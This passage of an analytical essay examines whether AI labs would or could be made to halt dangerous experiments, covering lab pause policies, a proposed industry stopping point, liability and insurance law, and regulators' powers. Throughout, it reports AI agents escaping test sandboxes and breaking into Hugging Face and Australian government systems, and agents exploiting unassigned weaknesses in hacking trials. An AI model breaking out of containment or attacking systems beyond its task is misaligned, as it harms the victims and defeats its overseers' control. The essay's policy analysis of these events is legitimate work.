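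An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security work.

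The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a small fraction of two large workforces. But their description is the closest anyone inside a lab has come to saying there is "no way" to contain the experiments, which is Huang's condition for a shutdown. Because neither company has said this, the employees' opinion has no effect under Huang's rule, however many of them share it.

Huang's milder rule, "don't ship the product", would allow either company to keep such a model and run it every day. Anthropic's spokesperson was right that this leaves much of the danger in place, and Klein had made the same point about the Hugging Face agents. That break-in showed, as Transformer noted, that models are running without guardrails inside AI companies. A model in development may not have finished its safety training, as OpenAI acknowledges, so it can be more dangerous in the lab than after release.

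Labs can also use a model widely before releasing it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Labs also use unreleased models to help build the next ones.

For a lab in a race, withholding a model from sale is easier than stopping training and testing. The lab loses sales, but it keeps the model and whatever help it provides with research. A lab that stops training and testing also gives up its lead. A company's record of withholding products would therefore be weak evidence that it would stop its experiments.

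### What the labs have promised to halt

Each of the three leading labs has a written policy on dangerous capabilities. The versions below may not be the latest, and OpenAI began rewriting its policy in August.

| Policy | What triggers it | What the lab must hold back | What rivals' conduct can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model reaches a "High" or "Critical" capability | At High, release; at Critical, development too, until safeguards are good enough | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
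| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic believes that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant | Development, for as long as both hold | The commitment lapses if Anthropic is not ahead |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A model reaches a "critical capability level" | General release, until the company approves a safety case | Google's adoption of the rules may depend on whether other labs adopt similar ones |

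Of the three policies, only OpenAI's has been publicly tested at its highest level. On 7 August the company decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and on 1 September it confirmed this. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI kept many Astra jobs paused in August but continued others under stricter security, and its September announcement was about safeguards for release. The Critical finding therefore led to a partial halt that lasted until OpenAI was satisfied with its own precautions.

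OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* keeps the decision inside the company. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. Huang would presumably approve, since he wants chief executives to make these decisions.

The last column of the table helps the labs' side more. Before Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver, all three companies had already left themselves room to do less if others were less careful. Rivalry was evidently a real consideration for them, not an excuse invented in September. OpenAI's exception required it to first confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was adjusting, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's change is more telling because it replaced an earlier commitment to pause training when its safeguards fell behind its models with one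 that applies only while the company is ahead.

### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

After OpenAI had paused twice on its own, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that no lab cross certain limits until people had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. "We must establish a stopping point," he said, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

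Pachocki would measure progress partly by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the logarithm reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2.

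The measure is flawed as a rule between competitors because labs cut text into fragments of different sizes. Suppose two models each have a total uncertainty of 1.5 about a word, on the logarithmic scale. A lab that cuts the word in two reports an average of 0.75 per fragment, and one that cuts it in three reports 0.5, although both models predict the word equally well. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) points out that Anthropic cuts words into more fragments than OpenAI does. A simple comparison would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit.

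Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, added on 4 December that each lab measures itself on its own private code. His better objection was that a limit on early training would push labs into more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. A cap on perplexity alone would have missed the improvement from GPT-4o to o1, two of OpenAI's older models. Both score near 0.904, but Anthropic's internal capability index puts them at 127 and 142.5. Testing every lab on the same text would deal with the problem of private code, and Pachocki did say that the limits should use other measurements too. Kaplan also wants outside evaluators inside the labs, but OpenAI's essays leave them out.

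On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". They also argued that a lab holding back alone can lose ground, according to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI wants its rivals to accept limits, so it has a reason to stress what it lost by going first. Even so, it has more experience of pausing alone than any other lab, and it doesn't want the next pause to depend on one lab acting alone.

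### Stopping for months

The setback from a pause can grow much faster than the length of the pause. Suppose two labs are level and a measure of their progress doubles every four months. If one stops for 11 days, the other will be about 6% ahead on that measure. If it stops for six months, the other will score nearly three times as high. The doubling time is invented, and a lab that resumes can copy some of what its rival has learned. But if AI systems do more of the research each month, as Amodei says, the setback from a long pause also grows each month.

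OpenAI also expected to resume work both times. In September it had a known gap to close and a list of tests to run. Neither pause came close to the situation covered by Huang's rule for closing a lab, in which engineers have no such list and the company can't tell its investors or staff when work will resume.

Repeated short pauses are more promising than this suggests. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it expects to "hit pause" again. A lab that stopped for 11 days every quarter would lose 44 days a year, or 12% of its time, without having to make any single ruinous decision. That would be a real slowdown, and one company could manage it alone. But it would probably require an incident each quarter, since every pause so far has followed one. Roon, a popular commentator on AI, asked the labs to pause "proactively" next time.

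Huang is therefore right about stops that last a few weeks and end with a repair. For stops of six months or more, the labs' account is more convincing, because their own policies make exceptions for rivals and no frontier lab is known to have accepted a loss on that scale. OpenAI put the largest training run on hold in August without announcing an end date. The length of that hold is a better test than either pause, and matters more than the 11 days in September. To stop for longer, a company would need to expect that continuing would hurt it more than falling behind, and Huang thinks the law already gives it reason to expect that.

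## Whether legal liability is enough to make a lab stop

Huang told Klein that a lab with experiments it could not contain would face ruinous claims: "it could be civil liabilities, it could be criminal liabilities." He wants the authorities to apply existing law. That would make a lab stop only if the law covers the harm its experiments do and the lab expects liability to cost more than stopping. American law covers harm from a chatbot already in use reasonably well, but it is much less suited to harm from an agent that escapes from a test.

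### What a victim or prosecutor has to prove

Most civil suits over accidents rest on negligence. The victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. Ramakrishnan concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only form of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs) that clearly applies to AI developers today. Negligence covers tests as well as products, because a company owes a duty of care to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

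OpenAI would have some trouble arguing that nobody could have foreseen the Hugging Face break-in. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* cites a paper, published on 11 May and co-written by OpenAI staff, about ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks used in the July test. In the paper's trials, GPT-5.5 completed 210 tasks, but 90 of these didn't count because the model had used a weakness other than the assigned one. Using an unassigned weakness in a trial is still very different from attacking another company.

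Carelessness is harder to prove when the industry has few settled standards of care. But the law professor Anat Lior told Axios that a court doesn't always need to look inside the model (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). If a self-driving car runs a red light, for example, the court can infer fault from that alone.

Product liability can be easier for a victim to establish, because in some cases the victim need only prove that a product was defective, not that anyone was careless. In 2025 a federal court in Florida held that a chatbot could count as a product. But product liability applies to companies that sell or otherwise distribute a product, and OpenAI was itself running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had bought. Ramakrishnan uses the break-in as an example of what product liability does not cover.

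The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows both prosecutions and civil suits. Its offences generally require someone to have knowingly or intentionally entered a computer. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, argue that a clause punishing reckless damage might still apply to OpenAI. Running a skilled hacking model with its safeguards off and a path to the internet could well be reckless, but the clause still requires the access to be intentional. They cite the 1991 appeal of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program did far more damage than he expected. However, Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI seems to have meant its agents to stay in the sandbox.

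According to Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), intent is easy to find when a person orders an agent to hack and hardest to find when the agent does something its developer never anticipated. But a company can't protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts, and ignored warnings count against it, so each escape weakens OpenAI's position. Huang's account of agents doesn't help a prosecutor. If an agent is only software with no will, the intent has to belong to a person at the lab.

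| Law | What the victim or prosecutor must show | Does it cover an agent under test? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The lab took too little care and caused injury or property damage | Yes, but seldom for purely financial losses |
| Product liability | The lab supplied a defective product that caused injury | Normally not, because the lab hasn't supplied it to anyone |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Somebody intended or knew of the unauthorised access | Only if a person at the lab had the required intent or knowledge |

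### Why a hacked company may recover nothing

Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion, clean its servers and replace stolen credentials. A court would probably treat most of the cost as financial loss, which negligence law covers only in narrow circumstances. The computer-crime law lets victims claim such costs, but it requires intent. A company that an agent hacked by accident could therefore be unable to recover most of its costs under either law.

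Ramakrishnan wants courts to close this gap by widening the duty of care. Developers would have to take care that their agents don't do anything that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it. He would also let a jury infer negligence from an agent's behaviour, much as the court in Lior's case would infer it from the red light.

The law firm Alston & Bird wrote at the end of July that no court had yet ruled on criminal liability for autonomous hacking. The closest civil case is Amazon's suit against Perplexity, whose shopping agent kept entering customers' accounts after Amazon had withdrawn permission. A judge applied ordinary computer-access law to the agent and ordered Perplexity to stop, but the order is on hold during an appeal. Perplexity knew where its agent was going, so the case offers little guidance on a lab's liability for a model that escapes.

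Hugging Face doesn't appear to have sued OpenAI. Once Nvidia owned Hugging Face, Huang was well placed to have existing law applied, but that would have meant suing OpenAI, one of Nvidia's large customers. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to keep its documents about the incident. A group of attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, but the suit concerns what it told users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. About a dozen earlier suits concern ChatGPT's effects on people, including deaths.

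In June, President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but an order can't remove the need to prove intent. Prosecutors in Britain may face the same obstacle. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a dangerous system should be an offence there.

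### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, seems to have gone further than other official bodies in investigating these incidents. Walker (2026) reported on the investigation on 30 September in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. On 14 October the FTC sent both companies civil subpoenas, which it uses to collect evidence before deciding whether to sue. In subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, it asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

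On 26 October, the day Anthropic pitched its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies also received demands, though the FTC didn't name them. The investigation was still open, and the agency planned to send demands to more organisations. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

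The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A deception case would depend on what the labs told customers about safety, which is presumably why the agency wants the marketing material. An unfairness case would have to show substantial injury to consumers, which doesn't easily describe a test that hit another company's servers. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It normally seeks an order, often lasting 20 years, and fines the company if it breaks the order. A lab might therefore pay little at first, even if the order changed how it runs its tests.

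### A company can't pay more than it owns

A large lab could easily pay for the harms discussed so far, but a disaster might cost more than it has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. The most he can lose is $30,000, so he takes no more care than if the harm were only that large. Likewise, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

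The same thing can happen to a very rich company if the possible harm is large enough. Take a lab worth $1 trillion, with an experiment that has a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. Stopping would cost the lab $30 billion. (All the figures are invented.)

- The expected harm to everyone is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion.
- The lab can lose no more than $1 trillion, so its expected liability is 1% of that, or $10 billion.
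- Stopping costs the lab $30 billion to avoid an expected $10 billion, so it continues.
- Society would gain $70 billion on average if it stopped, which is the $100 billion of expected harm minus the $30 billion cost.

The lab would stop only if it thought the chance of disaster was above 3%, because 3% of $1 trillion is $30 billion. For society, stopping is worthwhile at any chance above 0.3%. The calculation also overstates the law's deterrent effect, since it assumes that the lab would certainly lose in court. If the lab thought it had an even chance of winning, its expected liability would be $5 billion.

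In the earlier game between two labs, L stood for this expected liability in units of $10 billion, so L is 1 here. In the version where pausing alone was ruinous, a lab would pause while its rival continued only if L was above 3, or $30 billion. The liability Huang calls "incredible" may be real for the victims and still be too small to make a lab stop.

The problem doesn't undermine liability for every large accident. Amodei fears a botnet that causes hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which a $1 trillion company could in principle pay for. But much of that $1 trillion would reflect investors' expectations of future profits, and might vanish after a disaster. The prospect of losing it would still deter the owners, but the victims could collect less.

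### A reason not to look

Liability can also discourage a lab from learning what its agents have done. Anthropic found its agents' break-ins when it reviewed old test records after OpenAI's disclosure. Cohen and colleagues note that two of the three affected organisations hadn't noticed anything. If Anthropic hadn't looked, those two would not have known there was anyone to sue.

Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying in AI because everyone else relies so heavily on the labs to discover the risks. Good records can help a lab show that it took care, but they can also show that it knew about a danger, which exposes it to punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish). He adds that a lab facing a ruinous judgment may take bigger risks to try to earn enough to survive.

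Huang's rule depends on a lab admitting that it can't contain its experiments. If a lab put this in writing and carried on, it would give its opponents in court their best evidence. Liability is supposed to make such a lab close, but it also gives the lab a strong reason never to make the admission.

### Making labs pay for near misses

One proposed fix for liability is to make labs pay for disasters that could have happened, while they still have the money. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that deceives and coerces 100 people into a drug trial. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. Suppose the jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, which Weil would add as punitive damages of $20 million per victim.

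If a jury decided that the July test had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, the same method would add $1 billion to Hugging Face's claim. A board would take a claim of that size far more seriously than one for the cost of cleaning some servers.

The amount is hard to get right, however. A lab pays only if there is a near miss and somebody successfully sues over it. In the $1 trillion example, if the chance of that is one in ten, the award would have to be $1 trillion, everything the company has, for the lab to expect to pay the full $100 billion. A smaller award could still make this particular lab stop. It already expects $10 billion of liability and needs to expect another $20 billion, which is what a one-in-ten chance of paying $200 billion would add.

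Current law is far from allowing such awards. In Weil's example, punitive damages are 200 times the ordinary damages, but the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. Courts also require malice or recklessness. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* concedes that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened.

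A jury would also have to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Hinton and Huang disagree about whether it is 10% or zero, and the jury would hear experts who were just as far apart. Weil replies that a regulator has to estimate the risk too, at least implicitly, and has to do it before anything has gone wrong. That is fair, but a regulator can require a stronger sandbox without first deciding whether the risk is one in 100 or one in 10,000, while a jury's award would differ a hundredfold between the two.

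Weil accepts that his scheme fails if there are no near misses before the catastrophe. The escapes of 2026 are some reassurance that there will be. But the scheme would also make near misses more expensive for developers to reveal, so it would need something like Ramakrishnan's proposal for extra damages when a developer fails to look for harm or disclose it.

### Compulsory insurance

An insurer that covered the whole $10 trillion would have to charge at least $100 billion for a 1% risk. Stopping would cost the lab only $30 billion, so it would choose to stop. In this example, compulsory insurance would give the right result before anyone was hurt.

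No insurer could sell the policy, because the world's reinsurers, which insure the insurers, had less than $800 billion of capital between them in 2025. Requiring full cover would amount to a ban, while requiring only as much as the market can supply would leave most of the $10 trillion uncovered. Weil would accept a developer being unable to deploy its system if it can't get affordable cover or raise enough capital to insure itself. The requirement would have to take effect before testing, not just before deployment, to apply to Huang's "experiments".

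Insurance can also make a company less careful. In Shavell's model, a fully insured company takes the right amount of care if the insurer can see its precautions and adjust the premium, but takes none if the insurer can't. An insurer could inspect a sandbox fairly easily but would struggle to judge a model's alignment, which the labs themselves can't measure well.

Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Liability and Insurance Comments* that insurance depends on liability. A lab that doesn't expect to pay for harm has no reason to insure against it.

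### Strict liability and the case for stopping

Under strict liability, a lab would pay for the harm its systems caused no matter how careful it had been. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* proposes extending it to advanced AI. Victims would no longer have to prove what a reasonable lab would have done. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to apply strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful.

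Strict liability raises the chance that a lab will have to pay, but not the most it can pay. For very large harms, it can make the lab less careful than negligence would. Suppose the $1 trillion lab could halve its risk, from 1% to 0.5%, with better containment. Under strict liability, this would cut its expected liability from $10 billion to $5 billion, so it would spend up to $5 billion on the containment. Under negligence, if a court accepted the better containment as reasonable care, the lab would avoid all liability, so it would spend up to $10 billion. Halving the risk is worth $50 billion to society, far more than the lab would spend under either rule.

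But under negligence law, the lab would then carry on with the remaining 0.5% risk and owe nothing for it. Weil therefore argues that courts applying negligence law are good at judging whether a company took precautions but bad at judging whether it should have engaged in the activity at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He also cites a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, in which one judge said that if cricket can't be played on a ground without creating a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all."

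That is very close to Huang's rule for the labs, and it supports his belief that existing law can condemn an experiment that nobody can make safe. But the law would do so only after somebody had been hurt and had sued. The cricket club also won the case, because the House of Lords thought the risk was too small to make the club liable.

Ramakrishnan's other objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for the harm its model caused but wouldn't collect most of the benefits to other people, so it might hold back useful models. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt the people it protects, if their insurance costs rose by more than the added safety was worth to them. Both objections are stronger for a released model than for an escape, since Hugging Face got no benefit from being part of OpenAI's test.

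### What legislators have proposed

A proposal on the forum LessWrong, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, would address the intent problem by legally treating an AI's actions and intent as those of the company that deployed it. The law would then regard OpenAI itself as having hacked Hugging Face. Courts would have to decide what the AI intended, which Huang would presumably consider nonsense.

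Legislation has been more cautious. California's AB 316, passed in 2025, stops defendants from escaping civil liability merely because their AI acted autonomously, but the victim must still prove everything else. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act of 2025 would let people sue AI developers under a federal version of product liability. It would probably do little for the victims of a test, because product liability concerns commercial products, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. A European Union directive that takes effect in December 2026 makes it easier to claim for defective software, but it too is about commercial products.

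None of these measures addresses the judgment-proof problem. Shavell suggested criminal penalties for people who would not be careful if only their assets were at stake, since the threat of prison doesn't depend on what a company owns. Ramakrishnan would make directors and officers personally liable after a catastrophe if their company had not employed independent investigators. Their personal assets would cover very little of a $10 trillion loss, but they decide whether an experiment goes ahead, and they can hire investigators beforehand.

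In 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote in The Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now says they are appearing, and that the government or independent experts must have the power to check the labs before harm is done.

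## Which public authorities could close a lab

If a lab refuses to close, the "we" in Huang's statement has to mean someone with legal power over it. The United States has no regulator for AI labs comparable to those for aviation or nuclear power, so anyone who wanted to close a lab today would have to use a power that legislators created for another purpose.

| Authority | Power | Trigger | Speed | Does it reach training? |
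|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Require a licence before foreigners can have a model | National security risk | Same day, in June | Only by keeping foreign staff away from the model |
| Court, by injunction | Order a company to stop harmful conduct | A lawsuit showing that serious harm is likely | Days for a temporary order | Yes, in principle |
| Court, by receivership | Put an outsider in charge of the company | Usually the failure of milder orders | Months or years | Yes |
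| California and New York, under their frontier-model laws | Fines | Failure to publish safety plans or report incidents | After the breach | No |
| European Commission | Have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in the EU | Breach of the AI Act or a serious risk | Probably months | Barely |

### The voluntary framework

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on frontier models on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not require a licence to develop or release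 a model.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that this leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. But even full participation wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, because the 30 days count back from a planned release and the agents that broke in were still in training.

Trump couldn't have made the scheme compulsory just by signing a stronger order. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that courts would immediately block a permit system with no plausible basis in statute. President Biden's 2023 order went a little further than Trump's. It used a Korean War-era law on defence production to make developers report their largest training runs, but it didn't give anyone the power to stop a run. Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office.

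### How the Commerce Department withdrew two models

The administration imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days after signing an order that disclaimed licensing. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a firm that it needs permission for certain exports. Commerce has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. This one covered access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

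On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners from the controls, but only for Mythos. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day. Ordinary customers therefore went without Fable for 19 days, longer than OpenAI's September pause. The government needed no hearing, court order or new law to impose the controls.

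The public never saw the evidence. According to press reports, another company had warned officials about a way around the models' guardrails. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and said other models shared them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global.

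The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. The regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, so it does little to explain why the rule applied to Canadians.

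Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's best reply, that a foreign rival could ask a model masses of questions and train a copy on the answers. The essay compares this to the existing rules for software, under which showing a foreigner a finished program doesn't count as an export, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never settle the question.

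Commerce would have a stronger legal case for restricting a lab's own staff. Customers who send Claude questions never see its weights, but some of the engineers who build it do, and according to the Harvard essay, giving a foreign national access to weights is probably an export. A letter about a model still in training could therefore keep foreign engineers off the project, which would hurt any lab that relies on them, but American citizens and permanent residents could continue the training. Commerce would also have to show a risk of the model reaching the wrong foreigners, which is a different danger from a lab being unable to contain its agents.

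### Approval without a law

On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the treatment of Anthropic had made such requests hard to refuse. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called the arrangement involuntary pre-approval.

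The administration reportedly finished the framework in August and has kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered. Everything known about the framework concerns release, but an administration that wanted a lab to stop training could make a similar request, and after June the lab would probably take it seriously.

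### What a court could order

A court can order a company to stop training a model if the training is probably unlawful, and it can issue a temporary order within days. But somebody has to sue first. In federal court, a plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must show that it will probably win, that without the order it will probably suffer harm that money can't repair, and that the order is fair to both sides and in the public interest.

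To get an injunction, a company that has been hacked by a lab's model must show that it is likely to be hacked again. In 1983 the Supreme Court refused an injunction to a man whom Los Angeles police had put in a chokehold, because he couldn't show that they were likely to do it to him again. Hugging Face would have the same difficulty, since the next model to escape from OpenAI might attack somebody else. People who fear a catastrophe have an even weaker case. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, sued in Hawaii because they thought it might destroy the Earth. They lost, and the appeals court called their fear speculative.

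In 1984 a federal judge blocked the University of California from spraying genetically altered bacteria on a potato field, and the bacteria didn't go into a field until 1987. He could do so because a federal agency had approved the experiment without a proper environmental review. No agency approves an AI lab's training runs, so there is no approval to challenge in court.

A state attorney general looks better placed than a private plaintiff to get a lab closed. California's unfair competition law lets the attorney general seek an injunction against an unlawful or unfair business practice without having been harmed by it, and expressly allows the court to appoint a receiver. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco. Nobody has tried this against a lab over an escaped agent, and a judge would probably start with something narrower than a halt to training, such as an order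 to keep certain tests offline.

Receivership, which Marcus suggested for OpenAI, normally comes after such orders have failed. A federal judge put California's prison health care under a receiver in 2006, after the state had failed for years to carry out earlier orders. A receiver with no experience of frontier AI would also depend heavily on the staff whose judgement was in question.

A lab's admission that it had "no way" to contain its experiments would also help a plaintiff get an injunction, because it would be evidence of future harm.

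### California and New York

California's frontier-model law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for a frontier lab. The law does not authorize the state to halt a model.

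The law may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a much stronger bill that would have required developers to build in the means of a full shutdown before they began training.

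New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives labs 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed the ban. Both states also face federal opposition, since Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws.

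When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware also secured a commitment that a safety committee of its non-profit parent could halt the release of a model. The committee makes that decision, not the states, and the commitment mentions release but not training.

### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its November 2025 proposal to delay other parts of the Act did not change this date. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and request that the developer reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

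A hypothetical lab with $50 billion in revenue would face a fine of at most $1.5 billion. In the earlier liability example, stopping cost the lab $30 billion, so a fine alone wouldn't have persuaded it to stop, though losing European customers might have.

The Commission's power is limited because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The July agents were in training in the United States, where the Commission can do almost nothing. Purely internal use can also fall outside the Act, although the Act may cover an unreleased model that a lab uses to run its customer services. The procedure is also slow, since the Commission would normally collect information and may hold talks with the developer before requesting a recall.

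### The administration's objection, and the case for a regulator

On the day the Klein interview appeared, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global governance (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). He wanted allies to share in AI's benefits instead. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, reported that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and contrasted this even with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's position.

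The administration explains its reasoning most clearly in the June order, which attributes America's lead to its talent and to the government's refusal to burden the industry. The administration prefers to work with companies on security. This position has some merit, because a licensing agency could easily fall behind the technology, and Commerce acted within a day when officials were alarmed. Kratsios's objection is much stronger against a global body, which rival governments could obstruct, than against an American regulator.

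But the administration has already accepted that government must sometimes intervene. It rejects published rules for doing so. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June action the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and after the fact. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models since at least February. Because the administration published no criteria, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was responding to a dangerous model or punishing an opponent. Labs also can't prepare to meet criteria they haven't seen.

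The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. It cites two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further at the Security Council and called for licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, argued that the labs' own chiefs were saying that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them".

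A power to restrict models would still have to cover models in testing to address the problem Klein raised. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, comes closer to addressing it by asking for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate, and more visibility into how labs use models internally. A regulator needs this information because it can't stop a dangerous experiment it doesn't know about.

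### After the Australian break-in

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the intrusion into the Medicare portal "obviously unacceptable", and OpenAI apologised on 29 September for its slow notification (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). A later review by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Rapid review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in both timing and method. It also found that the government's own procedures were designed for malicious attacks and weren't built to recognise an incident of this kind.

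The review recommends that Australia consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, and calls for regulation with "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct". It also recommends encouraging frontier labs to do research and training in Australia, to give the government more leverage. The government has little now, because it can punish a foreign lab or refuse to buy its products but can't easily halt a training run in a data centre abroad. Attracting the labs would give Australia operations it could regulate, but also jobs and investment that it would be reluctant to lose.

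The US government's public response was much milder. Kratsios argued against a pause on the same day that Albanese disclosed the break-in, and the closest the US has come to a sanction is the FTC's investigation.

### Whether anybody could order a lab to stop training now

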